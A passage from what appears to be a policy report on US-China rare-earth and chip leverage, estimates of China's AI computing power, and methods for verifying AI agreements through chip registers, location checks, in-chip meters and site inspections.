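Others emphasise personal diplomacy. Xi broke protocol to greet Trump at the airport in Shenzhen on 18 November. Chinese officials seem to blame the new rule on hardliners in Washington rather than on Trump. Trump then publicly supported Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia, which Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, called a huge victory for China. But Wilder thinks the mineral extension was probably planned earlier.

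China's conduct in August helps to separate these explanations. After the United States restricted Chinese robots and power equipment, China tightened controls on drone exports and barred six American organisations from doing business in China. The Commerce Ministry called this response "overall restrained", according to China Daily's *Measures unveiled to counter US curbs* (2026). Neither the approaching party congress nor the regular meetings between Xi and Trump had stopped China from retaliating. But it chose weaker measures and kept minerals out of the dispute, as one would expect if it feared a larger American response. The evidence also fits the explanation that China is waiting to see how strictly the United States enforces the chip rule. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Commerce Ministry's institute, said that China was showing patience and still had many options.

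Mutual vulnerability is probably the main reason for the restraint, with the summits affecting its timing. If so, the restraint should outlast Trump and the congress but weaken as either country finds other suppliers. If personal diplomacy matters most, a quarrel between the two presidents could end the restraint much sooner.

The trade dispute remains unsettled despite the two-month extension. On 25 November, the day after China's announcement, the United States set out plans for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods over excess factory capacity, according to Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). The Straits Times had reported that such tariffs would not raise the overall rate above the level agreed in the truce. The truce expires on 10 January, and the suspension of China's gallium export ban expires on 27 January.

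### New mines and refineries

American production is growing from a low base. CSIS reports that the United States produced 8,900 tons of rare-earth compounds and metals in 2025, the most in decades and about a third of what it used. It imported the other 18,100 tons, 71% of them from China. China therefore supplied about 48% of American consumption by weight (0.71 × 18,100 ÷ 27,000). But weight is a poor measure of vulnerability, because much of the total is cheap lanthanum that China does not restrict, while a shortage of a few tons of yttrium can shut down a jet engine factory.

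The US government has committed more than $7.3 billion to rare-earth projects. It has become the largest shareholder in MP Materials, which runs the country's main rare-earth mine, and has guaranteed the company $110 a kilogram for its neodymium and praseodymium for ten years. The market price of the oxides averaged $69 in 2025. At that price the government would owe the company $41 a kilogram. Without the guarantee, Chinese producers could bankrupt the company by selling at low prices. A lasting truce would increase this risk for companies without a guarantee, since plentiful Chinese supply lowers prices.

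Allies are also making progress in developing supplies outside China. In 2025 the Australian company Lynas became the first outside China to produce dysprosium oxide in commercial quantities, at a refinery in Malaysia. The United States, Japan and Australia are also backing a plant in Western Australia that should eventually produce about a tenth of the world's gallium. The United States has signed more than 40 mineral agreements during Trump's second term, though most are not legally binding.

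Japan's experience suggests that replacing Chinese supplies will be slow. China restricted rare-earth exports to Japan during a territorial dispute in 2010, and Japan has paid for alternatives ever since, including a $250 million investment in Lynas. Japan got roughly 90% of its rare earths from China then and still gets about 70% from there. The United States is spending far more, but it also has to build a magnet industry, which Japan already had.

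CSIS expects current projects to meet a considerable part of American defence needs by the end of the decade, but is less sure about commercial demand. But from 1 January 2027, American arms manufacturers may not use rare earths or magnets from China, and CSIS doubted in 2026 that all of them could comply. China already forbids sales to American military users, so both governments will soon prohibit the same trade.

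### Comparison with nuclear deterrence

An analyst quoted by Domino Theory, an online magazine, said after the Busan meeting that rare earths had balanced American leverage over AI chips and created "a form of mutual deterrence". The comparison works in one important respect, because neither country can destroy the other's chokepoint by acting first. If the United States banned every chip sale tomorrow, China would still have its refineries, much as a country's hidden submarines would survive an attack on its airfields. A surprise cutoff therefore brings little advantage, except against a rival that has not yet built up stockpiles.

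Mineral threats are much easier to carry out than nuclear ones because a government can do it by degrees. A Chinese official can delay a licence, restrict a single element or limit the quantity that one customer receives. Asia Society's *Asia ASAP* predicted that China might use the truce to build the staff and procedures for controls like these. Small steps let leaders stop partway in a crisis, but they also make it tempting to start, since a 9% cut in magnet supplies risks very little. A threat that carries so little risk for the government making it may also not deter much.

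The two governments use trade restrictions often enough to learn what to expect from each other. China announced new mineral restrictions at least six times between July 2023 and October 2025, whereas no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. American officials learned how little stock their carmakers held, and Chinese officials learned that the United States would trade an export control for magnets. This makes a gross misjudgement less likely, but each government has also seen pressure work and so has a reason to try it again.

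The largest difference is that economic threats weaken over time. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences, partly so that each would stay vulnerable to the other. The United States and China have made no such agreement about chips and minerals, and both are spending heavily to end their vulnerability. Each use of a chokepoint speeds up that effort, so a government that wants to keep its leverage should use it sparingly. But a government that expects to lose its leverage soon has an incentive to use it first, as an air force does when its bombers could be destroyed on the ground.

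The two kinds of dependence will probably not end at the same time. If American arms makers have most of the rare earths they need by about 2030, and China still lacks EUV machines until the late 2030s, China will be more exposed than the United States for several years. CSIS considers this an advantage of new mines, because fear of losing rare earths has repeatedly held back American tariffs and export controls. But it may be a drawback for strategic stability. China's leaders can expect some continued access to foreign technology partly because they can retaliate if they lose it. In the model of trade and war described earlier, mineral leverage raises p, the chance that China keeps its supplies in peacetime. The dependent state in the model's example was deterred only while p stayed above 0.35, so even a modest fall in p could end deterrence.

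New supply also has a stabilising effect. China would very likely stop rare-earth exports to the United States in a war over Taiwan, and American factories would then struggle to replace missiles. If Chinese leaders count on that, they will expect to gain more from fighting, which raises N. Weapons use only a small share of the rare earths the United States consumes, so a stockpile and a few refineries could remove most of this military weakness. Carmakers and other civilian buyers would still depend on China, so the United States would still have a reason to hold back on new chip controls.

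## Counting China's AI computing power from outside

The United States and China have learned from trade disputes how badly each can hurt the other's factories, but not how much computing power the other has for AI. A government that does not know this may prepare for the worst. Outsiders used to be able to estimate part of China's computing power from chip exports, but exports reveal less as China makes more of its own chips. Information about China's supercomputers has already become scarcer in a similar way.

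### The missing supercomputers

The TOP500 lists the world's fastest supercomputers every June and November. Operators enter a machine by running a standard calculation called Linpack and submitting the result. Chinese centres used to take part eagerly, and their machines held first place from 2013 to 2017. Jack Dongarra, an American computer scientist who co-founded the list, described a place in the top ten as "a trophy a country had to boast about" in the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China has more supercomputer power than any other country*.

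Accounts differ on when Chinese centres stopped submitting machines to the TOP500 list, but about 2021 fits the evidence best. insideHPC's *Trying to Read China's New Top 100 Supercomputing List* (2025) gives 2017, Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth* gives about 2021, and a Reuters article in The Express Tribune (2026) gives 2023. 2017 is too early, because China still had 173 machines on the list in 2022, more than any other country, and most computers drop off within a few years. 2023 is too late for the fastest machines, because a Chinese scientist involved in the work said in 2022 that submissions had "halted indefinitely", according to South China Morning Post's *China’s supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight falls to sixth place*.

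The scientist blamed "trade frictions" with the United States, which had by then blacklisted at least 12 Chinese supercomputing organisations. A commentary in the Global Times warned that companies that did well on the list might face harsher sanctions. Dongarra has said for years that Chinese researchers told him they weren't allowed to submit. In a Wall Street Journal interview summarised by Asia Financial, he said China had faster computers than the best American ones but feared tougher American measures if it boasted about them. These accounts agree with each other and with the timing, though none is an official explanation.

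Outsiders learned about the missing machines largely from scientific papers. Two of them, OceanLight and Tianhe-3, appeared in papers submitted for the Gordon Bell Prize, a supercomputing award. Entrants describe how many processors their program used and how fast it ran, which gives a minimum size for the machine. The paper that won in 2021 reported a run on about 42 million processor cores, four times as many as China's previous top supercomputer had. China's own list of its top 100 supercomputers also omits these machines.

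China returned to the TOP500 in June 2026 with LineShine, a machine in Shenzhen that took first place with 2.198 exaflops, or 2.198 billion billion calculations a second (TOP500, *LineShine Debuts at No. 1*, 2026). LineShine uses Chinese-designed processors, so publicizing it exposed fewer supplies that Washington could cut off. This suggests that a separate chip industry could make China more open about its computing power, although OceanLight also had Chinese processors and stayed hidden. Dongarra (2026) notes in *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* that nobody has stated who made LineShine's processors or on what process. Sanctions could still hurt a foundry that uses foreign tools. The November list had no other big new Chinese system (TOP500, 2026).

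The list is a poor measure of AI computing power. LineShine came only fourth in a test that resembles AI training more closely. The large American technology companies do not enter their AI systems, and Jimmy Goodrich, a researcher at the University of California, told Reuters that LineShine would not make the top five if they did.

### Ways of counting chips

Analysts usually express AI computing power in H100-equivalents. For each type of chip, they divide the number of 8-bit calculations it can do in a second by the H100's 1,979 trillion, then multiply by the number of chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses this measure, as does Epoch AI. The measure doesn't account for memory or software, so it probably makes Huawei's chips look better than they are.

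Chips sold by a listed company are the easiest to count. Nvidia publishes its revenue every quarter, and analysts can divide it by estimated prices to estimate how many chips it sold. Epoch AI used financial reports and analysts' estimates to estimate a world total of more than 15 million H100-equivalents, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*.

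Satellite photographs show a data centre's size, and its cooling equipment and power lines give a rough idea of how much electricity it uses. To estimate its computing power, analysts also need to know which chips are inside. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts OpenAI's computing power in 2025 at 1.7 million H100-equivalents and its electricity needs at 1.9 gigawatts, or about 1.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent. At that rate, a 100-megawatt site would hold about 90,000 H100-equivalents, but only 45,000 if its chips needed twice as much electricity for the same work.

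Huawei does not publish how many AI chips it makes, so Epoch AI works backwards from the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Part of its estimate for 2026 depends on how much foreign memory Huawei still had in storage:

1. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of the 13 million stacks that Chinese companies had stockpiled, or 10.4 million.
2. By the end of 2025 Huawei had used four stacks in each of about 300,000 Ascend 910B chips and eight in each of 610,000 910Cs, a total of 6.1 million.
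3. Epoch AI assumes that one chip in five fails during packaging, so Huawei must have used up about 7.6 million stacks.
4. That leaves 2.8 million stacks, enough for 280,000 more working 910Cs after similar losses.

The answer depends heavily on the first assumption, Huawei's share of the stockpile. If Huawei got 70%, it could make only 150,000 more chips, and if it got 90%, it could make 410,000. Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which it calls highly speculative, is even less certain. Epoch AI took the monthly revenue of two Samsung distributors, counted everything above the usual level as sales of smuggled HBM, and divided by an assumed price of $15 a gigabyte.

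The table shows how each method suffers when chips no longer come from abroad.

| Method | With imported chips | With chips that China makes and uses itself |
|---|---|---|
| Company sales | Nvidia publishes its revenue | Huawei does not publish its chip sales, though some smaller designers do |
| Customs records | Each chip crosses at least one border | Only machines, materials and some memory cross a border |
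| Foundry capacity and yield | Analysts know TSMC's main customers fairly well | SMIC publishes its total capacity but keeps its yields secret |
| Satellite images | Show buildings and cooling equipment | No change |
| Electricity use | Analysts know how much power each Nvidia chip needs | Harder to convert into computing power |
| Disclosures by users | Chinese internet companies discuss their spending with investors | No change unless the government stops them |

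### What trade records reveal about smuggling

If Malaysia exports servers to China, both countries should record roughly the same value. But Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that in 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. If a server with eight AI chips costs around $400,000, the gap would represent about 64,000 chips.

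Nanos and colleagues, of SemiAnalysis, found a much bigger mismatch for Taiwan. China records server imports from Taiwan worth 75 times the exports Taiwan reports sending there. They explain that most countries' trade figures disagree and that this gap is partly innocent. Taiwan records a server's next destination, while China records its origin. A server that travels from Taiwan to China through Malaysia therefore counts as a Taiwanese export to Malaysia and a Chinese import from Taiwan, even if the sale was legal. The customs category also includes ordinary servers, which the United States does not restrict.

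The better evidence from Nanos and colleagues is the price of the servers. Those reaching China through Malaysia and Indonesia were worth $350,000–450,000 each on average, far more than an ordinary server, and the average rose sharply in 2026. They estimate that the trade was worth at least $11 billion that year. Some of the servers may have held H200s that the United States had licensed, though few licensed H200s had reached mainland China by August. The prices are therefore good evidence that many AI servers reached China, but weaker evidence of how many did so illegally.

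Chinese customs records of smuggled Nvidia chips exist partly because the smuggling breaks American law, so importers have less reason to hide the chips from Chinese officials. A Huawei chip shipped from a factory in Shanghai to a data centre in Inner Mongolia doesn't pass through customs, so it creates no such record.

### Why China's share could be 5% or 15%

Pham and Scholten, cited earlier, put the United States' share of the world's high-end AI computing power at 74% and China's at about 15%. The 74% figure comes from Haag's *The State of AI Competition in Advanced Economies* (2025), a note from the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. Haag puts China's share at 14%. MUFG, a bank, gives 75% and 15% in its chart *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), and credits the Federal Reserve and Epoch AI.

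Haag used Epoch AI data on individual AI supercomputers up to July 2025. The data cover only 10–20% of the world's capacity, so the American and Chinese shares could be far off if outsiders find one country's machines more easily than the other's. Haag calls the Chinese figures unreliable because China conceals its smuggling and domestic production. Even a correct count of chips could overstate what China can do with them. Chinese media reported in early 2025 that up to 80% of the country's newly built computing capacity was idle.

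Epoch AI later counted chips by owner instead, in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, and put Chinese companies' share at just over 5% of the world total at the end of 2025. That share leaves out smuggled chips, which Epoch AI separately estimates at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. If the world total is 15 million, 5% is 750,000, and adding the smuggled chips gives China about 9%. The low and high ends of the smuggling range give about 7% and 16%. Smuggling alone could therefore account for most of the difference between Epoch AI's ownership figure and Haag's.

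The numbers still do not fully agree. Epoch AI says that 660,000 would be about a third of China's computing power, which implies a total near 2 million, but the sum here is 1.4 million. The world total may be too low, or the ownership data may omit chips from smaller Chinese designers.

| Estimate | Period | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haag | July 2025 | AI supercomputers that outsiders have identified | China 14%, United States 74% |
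| Epoch AI | End of 2025 | Leading AI chips by owner, without smuggled ones | Chinese companies just over 5% |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | Smuggled chips | 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | Huawei's output, mainly from memory supply | 880,000 H100-equivalents |
| Nanos and colleagues | Late 2026 | Restricted Nvidia chips in China, from trade records and private sources | Over 1.5 gigawatts |
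| Institute for Progress | Forecast for end of 2027 | Sources of China's advanced computing power | Nearly a third rented abroad, 7% smuggled |

At OpenAI's ratio of electricity to computing power, 1.5 gigawatts would support about 1.3 million H100-equivalents. That is within Epoch AI's range for smuggled computing power but twice its central estimate. The estimate by Nanos and colleagues covers most of an additional year, so the two may not disagree much.

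The Institute for Progress forecast reported by The Straits Times implies less smuggling than Epoch AI estimates. The think tank projected that China would be renting 2.8 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027. If those are nearly a third of China's total, the total is between 8 and 9 million, and the smuggled share of 7% is about 600,000. Epoch AI thinks the smuggled total had probably passed that number by the end of 2025. The American rule of November 2026 has since made the rental part of the forecast doubtful.

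### Nvidia's share of the Chinese market

Market analysts disagree even about Nvidia's share of the Chinese market, though Nvidia publishes far more than Huawei does. IDC put the 2025 share at 55%, or 2.2 million of about 4 million cards, according to Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market*. Bernstein, a brokerage, put it at about 40% (39% in some reports), roughly level with Huawei's, according to *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026).

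Part of the difference arises because IDC counts every card equally, however powerful it is. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold 4.5 million AI chips worldwide in 2025. China can hardly have bought nearly half of them in a year when the United States and then China itself stopped most sales of the H20, so IDC must be including many weaker cards. An estimate based on revenue or computing power would give Nvidia a different share.

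The date of an estimate matters too. TMTPost's *Nvidia Share of China AI‑Chip Market to Shrink to 8% by 2026* (2025), published that December, reported Bernstein's figure for 2025 as 54%. Bernstein later revised that figure by almost as much as its new one differs from IDC's.

Estimates for 2026 are further apart. Bernstein forecast that Nvidia would have 8% of China's AI chip market, while IDC found that it had 34% in the first half of the year and Huawei had 28%, according to TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Nvidia's 34% represents 678,000 accelerators, although Jensen Huang said around the end of that period that Nvidia had earned nothing from H200s in China. 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) notes that IDC did not specify which products it had counted or whether they included Nvidia's B200 and B300, which the United States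 does not allow China to buy. The 678,000 could be mostly modest graphics cards or could include many smuggled top-end chips, which would give China much more AI computing power.

### How home-made chips add to the error

A simple sum shows how self-sufficiency could make China harder to measure. Suppose China has one million H100-equivalents, and that outsiders know the number of imported chips to within 10% and the number of home-made ones to within 50%. If h is the home-made share, and both errors go in the same direction, then

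total error = 10% × (1 − h) + 50% × h.

| Home-made share | Error in imported chips | Error in home-made chips | Total error | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60,000 | 200,000 | 26% | 740,000 to 1.26 million |
| 60% | 40,000 | 300,000 | 34% | 660,000 to 1.34 million |
| 80% | 20,000 | 400,000 | 42% | 580,000 to 1.42 million |

If the two errors are independent, they sometimes cancel out, but the total still rises, from about 21% to 40%.

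The error rates are invented, but 50% is plausible for home-made chips. Epoch AI's central estimate of Huawei's output in 2026 is just under 4% of Nvidia's, and the top of its range is 6%, about 50% higher. A home-made share of 80% is also realistic. The research firm TrendForce expects Chinese designs to take nearly 80% of the country's AI server market in 2026, up from 66% in 2025 (Deng, 2026, *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*). This forecast covers only new equipment, so the home-made share of all chips in use will rise more slowly.

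### Worst-case planning and surprise

Military planners tend to prepare for the upper end of a range, because underestimating a rival seems more dangerous than overspending. Suppose two equal powers each want only to match the other, but each builds up to its highest plausible estimate of the other's power. With an error of 26%, each round of building multiplies the target by 1.26, and after four rounds it is 2.5 times the original. With an error of 42%, it is four times. American fears of a missile gap led to a similar build-up.

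Underestimating China's computing power by this much could drive a race if the two countries were close, but it would not make China look level today. If the true figure for China were 42% higher than Haag's 14%, it would be about 20%, still far below the American 74%. American companies are also building data centres mainly to serve customers, and would probably build most of them however much computing power China had.

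Surprise is a more immediate danger, because one project needs only a small part of a country's chips. In the last row of the table, outsiders could miss 420,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 386,000 in 2024, so outsiders could miss a secret Chinese programme with as much computing power as OpenAI had that year.

In January 2025 DeepSeek released a model close to the best American ones, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in a day. DeepSeek had reported training the underlying model on 2,048 Nvidia chips. Alexandr Wang, who then ran the American company Scale AI, said that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s. Both figures could be right, since a company may own many more chips than it uses for one model, but outsiders could not determine how many DeepSeek had. Some Americans concluded that the export controls had failed, and others that the government should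 tighten them. If something similar happened during a crisis over Taiwan, a government might decide that its estimates of the rival's computing power were worthless and assume the worst. It might, for example, sabotage the rival's data centres to prevent the rival from gaining a permanent lead.

### What China would find hard to hide

Chinese companies publish many of their best models as open weights, which anyone can download and run. Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and a week later government institutes in Britain and the United States published a joint assessment of its hacking ability. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) summarises the results, which are more useful to a defence planner than a count of chips. On a simulated company network where a complete break-in took 32 steps, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading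 American models. It finished once in ten attempts, while the strongest American models finished six or seven times.

Outsiders can also use published details to check how much computing power it took to train a model. Training takes roughly six calculations per parameter in use for each token (piece of a word) in the training data. DeepSeek reported 37 billion parameters in use at a time and 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations. It also reported about 2.8 million hours of chip time, so each chip would have done some 330 trillion calculations a second. That is well within what the chips can do, so the reported chip time is plausible. But the method works only for models that companies choose to describe, and a military programme would not publish anything.

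A domestic chip industry also creates new sources of information. SMIC, CXMT and several AI chip designers publish accounts, and IDC tracks 11 Chinese chipmakers. Tencent and Alibaba tell investors when they run short of chips. Laboratories can take apart the chips they manage to buy, which is how outsiders learned that TSMC had made parts of the Ascend 910C. Huawei is the biggest gap because it is not listed on a stock exchange. The Chinese government could also stop some of these disclosures, as it apparently did with those about supercomputers, though companies that raise money from investors must still give them some information.

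Governments have sources that the public does not, including spies, intercepted messages and former employees. ChinaTalk's article expresses hope that the United States has a credible secret estimate of China's computing power. It may well have one, in which case the public ranges exaggerate the uncertainty. But secret estimates are harder for outsiders to correct, and American intelligence was badly wrong about Soviet missiles.

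The sum above also makes the old trade look more transparent than it was, because it assumes that outsiders can count imported chips to within 10%. That is hardly true of smuggled ones, for which the top of Epoch AI's range is more than five times the bottom. Suppose that of the million H100-equivalents, 40% are home-made, 30% are legal imports and 30% are smuggled, and that outsiders know the smuggled ones only to within 60%. The total error is then

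50% × 0.4 + 10% × 0.3 + 60% × 0.3 = 41%.

If China later made 80% of its chips and imported the rest legally, the error would be almost the same, at 42%. China's computing power becomes harder to estimate when home-made chips replace legal imports, but barely so when they replace smuggled chips. Since legal sales of Nvidia's best chips ended years ago, the split has probably increased the uncertainty by less than the first calculation suggests. More information may be lost from rented computing power, because operators of foreign data centres could see what their Chinese customers used.

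### What China can see of American laboratories

Chinese analysts can estimate American computing power fairly easily. Nvidia and the largest American data centre owners publish detailed accounts, and analysts can folltheir building projects through news reports and satellite images. Epoch AI's public figures for OpenAI rise from 103,000 H100-equivalents in 2023 to 1.7 million in 2025. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI used about half of its computing power in 2025 for research and training and half to serve users.

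The models are harder to judge. American companies keep the weights of their best models secret and may use a model internally for months before announcing it. Woodward and Rogoyski report that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic, a leading American AI company, to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models, even inside the United States. The department apparently acted out of concern about hacking. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone. If such licensing becomes normal, it will also stop Chinese researchers from testing American models as British and American institutes tested Kimi K3.

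Espionage may fill part of the gap. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding agent to attack about thirty organisations, including technology companies. The AI did an estimated 80–90% of the hands-on work, though only a few of the attacks succeeded. China could learn from stolen documents what American laboratories are working on, but its officials could not be sure they had found the most important project.

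The United States can therefore test many of China's best models but is less sure how many chips China has, while China can count American chips but knows less about the newest American models. China's uncertainty may be more dangerous, because a laboratory can make a large advance within months on chips it already owns. Knowing exactly how many chips the laboratory had would do little to reassure a Chinese government that feared such an advance. American uncertainty about chips, by contrast, is limited by how fast factories and memory supplies allow production to grow, so even a poor estimate puts a bound on how many chips China could have next year.

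## Verifying AI agreements when each side makes its own chips

Two governments that cannot count each other's chips from outside could agree to allow inspections. Verification is how the parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it, and most proposals for verifying limits on AI begin with chips. These proposals were mostly designed for a single supply chain, in which a rule applied at TSMC or Nvidia would cover almost everyone. As China's own chip industry grows, such a rule will cover a smaller share of the chips that matter.

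### Why designers of agreements start with chips

Chips are easier to control than AI models, which anyone with access can copy in minutes, or training methods, which can spread by word of mouth. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) surveys 20 possible mechanisms for governing AI through hardware from an engineer's point of view and gives three reasons for the approach: large training runs need buildings and electricity that outsiders can detect, governments can withhold chips from buyers they distrust, and the number of calculations used in training gives a rough measure of what a model can do.

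The chips also come from only a few companies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) reports that many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three manufacturers worldwide, while each item on the control list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries, has between 6 and 59. China is now adding its own supplier at most of those steps in the AI supply chain, though usually a weaker one.

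Chips are an imperfect measure of AI capability because better methods let developers do more with the same hardware. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes lowering the permitted amount of computing whenever a model reaches a given level of performance with less of it than before. Under a treaty between the United States and China, both governments would have to agree on each reduction.

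The proposals differ in what they could prove and in how much they depend on who makes the chips.

| Check | What it would show | Readiness | If China makes its own chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of chips | Who owns each declared chip | Could start now | Only as complete as China's reports |
| Location check | That a chip is within a certain distance of a known place | Working software for recent Nvidia chips | Needs Chinese chips with keys that others trust |
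| Meter or limit inside the chip | How much the chip has calculated, or a cap on it | Years of research needed | China would have to build it in |
| Data centre inspection | How many chips a site has, and roughly what they do | Partly usable now, untested against cheating | Works with any maker's chips |
| Factory inspection | How many chips a country produces | Familiar from arms control, untried on chips | Works if China admits inspectors |

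### Registers

A register would list every advanced chip by serial number, and chip owners would report each sale or move. Al Ramiah and colleagues include a register in their plan for a "pause button", a system for halting AI training above an agreed size. Belfield proposes a register as the first step towards a treaty on chips.

Inspectors could check declared chips cheaply. Suppose a company has registered 100,000 chips and secretly moved 1% of them elsewhere. If inspectors ask to see n chips at random, the chance that at least one is missing is

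1 − 0.99ⁿ.

If 1% of the chips on a register violate an agreement, inspecting 299 chosen at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one violation. But sampling cannot find a chip that was never registered. When TSMC makes nearly all the world's AI chips, inspectors can use its production records to check whether the register is complete, but the only production records for SMIC's chips are in China.

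### Location checks

To check a chip's location, a server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the signature. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip that replies after t milliseconds is at most 100 × t km away.

A chip in southern Malaysia might answer a server in Singapore in 5 milliseconds, which puts it within 500 km. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so no reply from there could arrive in under 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can add delay but cannot remove it, so the chip cannot seem nearer than it is unless someone extracts the key. The method works less well near a border. Hanoi, for example, is only about 150 km from China, a distance that ordinary network delays could hide.

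Location checks are more useful for export controls than for a treaty. They can show that a chip sold to Malaysia has not gone to China. But a treaty would mostly concern chips that are legitimately in China or the United States, and knowing where those chips are would do little to show how they are being used.

### Meters and limits inside the chip

A meter inside the chip would count its calculations, so that inspectors could tell whether its owner had taken part in a forbidden training run. A limit would go further and restrict the chip's use. Under one version, called offline licensing, the chip does a set amount of work and then stops until it receives a new authorisation code.

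Ansari compares three designs. The first spreads about 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would use at most 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in Nvidia's H100, but every block is exposed to tampering. The second puts a single guard processor in a sealed enclosure between the chip and the outside world. This is easier to protect, but all the chip's data has to pass through it, and nobody has published how much that would slow the chip down. The third and cheapest design uses performance counters that the H100 already has. Nvidia built these for finding faults, and an owner who controls the chip's firmware (its built-in software) could probably falsify them.

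None of these features is ready for a treaty. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take four more years for enough of the new chips to come into use. Counting from April 2026, when the survey was dated, that would be between late 2031 and 2034. The survey warns that the concentration of chipmaking, which makes it possible to impose such features, may not last that long. This concentration has already partly ended for China's new purchases, since Chinese-designed chips now fill most of the country's new AI servers.

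Ansari suggests an easier standard, under which tampering remains possible but leaves evidence. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, already uses seals that show whether someone has opened a container of uranium, though they do not prevent it. This standard would suit two states that want warning of cheating, but it would not make either trust a security feature that the other had designed.

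Britain and Norway began working on a similar problem in 2007, jointly designing a device to confirm that an object was a nuclear warhead without revealing how it was built. If the host supplies several identical devices, the inspector can choose one to use and another to take apart. The United States and China could do the same with a chip meter, but they would first have to let each other's engineers study their best processors.

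### Inspecting data centres and factories

Inspectors at a data centre could count servers and compare the number with the site's electricity use, without relying on verification features in the chips. Ansari rates power monitoring as usable now for finding large sites, but notes that no one has published how often it would misclassify weather forecasting or other heavy computing as AI training. Software that combines power data with network traffic and chip activity has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model when users were honest, but nobody has systematically tested it on users who disguise their work.

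*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) also proposes separate monitoring devices that inspectors would attach to the chips or their network connections. A device on a cable has an advantage over a meter inside the chip because it can work with both Nvidia and Huawei processors. Most of this equipment still has to be built and tested.

Data centre inspections share the register's weakness, since they cover only sites that inspectors know about. Factory inspections would help find chips held elsewhere by establishing how many there should be in total. Counting wafers is easy, but a factory could lie about its yield, the share of chips that work. At the 35% yield assumed earlier for the Ascend 950's dies, a wafer gives about 62 good dies. If the factory reported 30%, inspectors would expect only 53. A plant processing 5,000 wafers a month could then hide about 530,000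 dies a year, enough for 265,000 Ascend 950s. To verify the yield, inspectors would have to see the rejected dies or count the memory and packaging materials used with the good ones.

Arms control offers precedents for monitoring what a rival makes for itself. Under the 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, American inspectors lived beside the gates of the Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and checked what came out, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The two countries' missiles had no suppliers in common. Iran built its own centrifuges, and under the 2015 nuclear agreement inspectors monitored the workshops that made the rotors. Chips are much easier to hide than missiles, but a project on the scale of a leading AI company needs tens of thousands of them in buildings with large power supplies.

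### Belfield's bargain of chips for safeguards

Belfield's plan is based on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, under which countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections, in return for help with civilian nuclear technology. An International AI Agency would check that each member regulated its largest training runs. Companies would notify their government before a run, protect the model from theft, report how they used their data centres and submit the model for independent tests. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, countries that failed the agency's checks could not import advanced chips.

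The plan's reward at every stage is access to chips, which is worth less to China the better its own chips become. The reward would be large for the next several years, because Nvidia's chips are far better than Huawei's. But in 2026 the Chinese government kept hundreds of thousands of licensed H200s out of the mainland, even though the conditions on them were far lighter than international inspection of China's AI industry, so it would probably want more than chips in return for safeguards.

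The history of the NPT supports the same conclusion. China built a bomb without assistance under the treaty, tested it in 1964 and joined only in 1992, as a recognised nuclear power that did not have to open its whole programme to inspectors. India never joined and also built its own bomb. In 2008 the exporting countries agreed to sell India the nuclear fuel and technology its reactors needed, and India opened its civilian reactors to inspectors but not its military ones. If China has its own chip industry, it might accept a similar deal that allows inspectors into data centres that use imported chips but not into those that use Huawei's. The United States would then learn less about the projects that worry it most than about China's other projects.

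An agreement could still give China knowledge of what American laboratories are doing, which it cannot get from its own chip factories. Inspections on both sides would address its fear of a sudden American advance. Belfield's plan offers China little of this knowledge at first. It also envisions a joint AI project led by the United States and its allies, and leaves agreements with adversaries to that project's last stage. An agreement between two self-sufficient countries would resemble the missile treaties, in which each side accepted the limits it imposed on the other, more than the NPT, in which suppliers set conditions for buyers.

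### The H20 security dispute

A safeguard that one side trusts can become a threat to the other, as happened in the summer of 2025. In May, American legislators introduced the Chip Security Act, which would have required location checks on exported AI chips within six months. On 23 July, the White House's AI plan recommended exploring the same idea. Eight days later, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoors" (hidden means of access) in the H20, a chip that Washington had just agreed to let Nvidia sell again. The regulator cited the legislators' proposals and unnamed American experts who had apparently called Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology mature.

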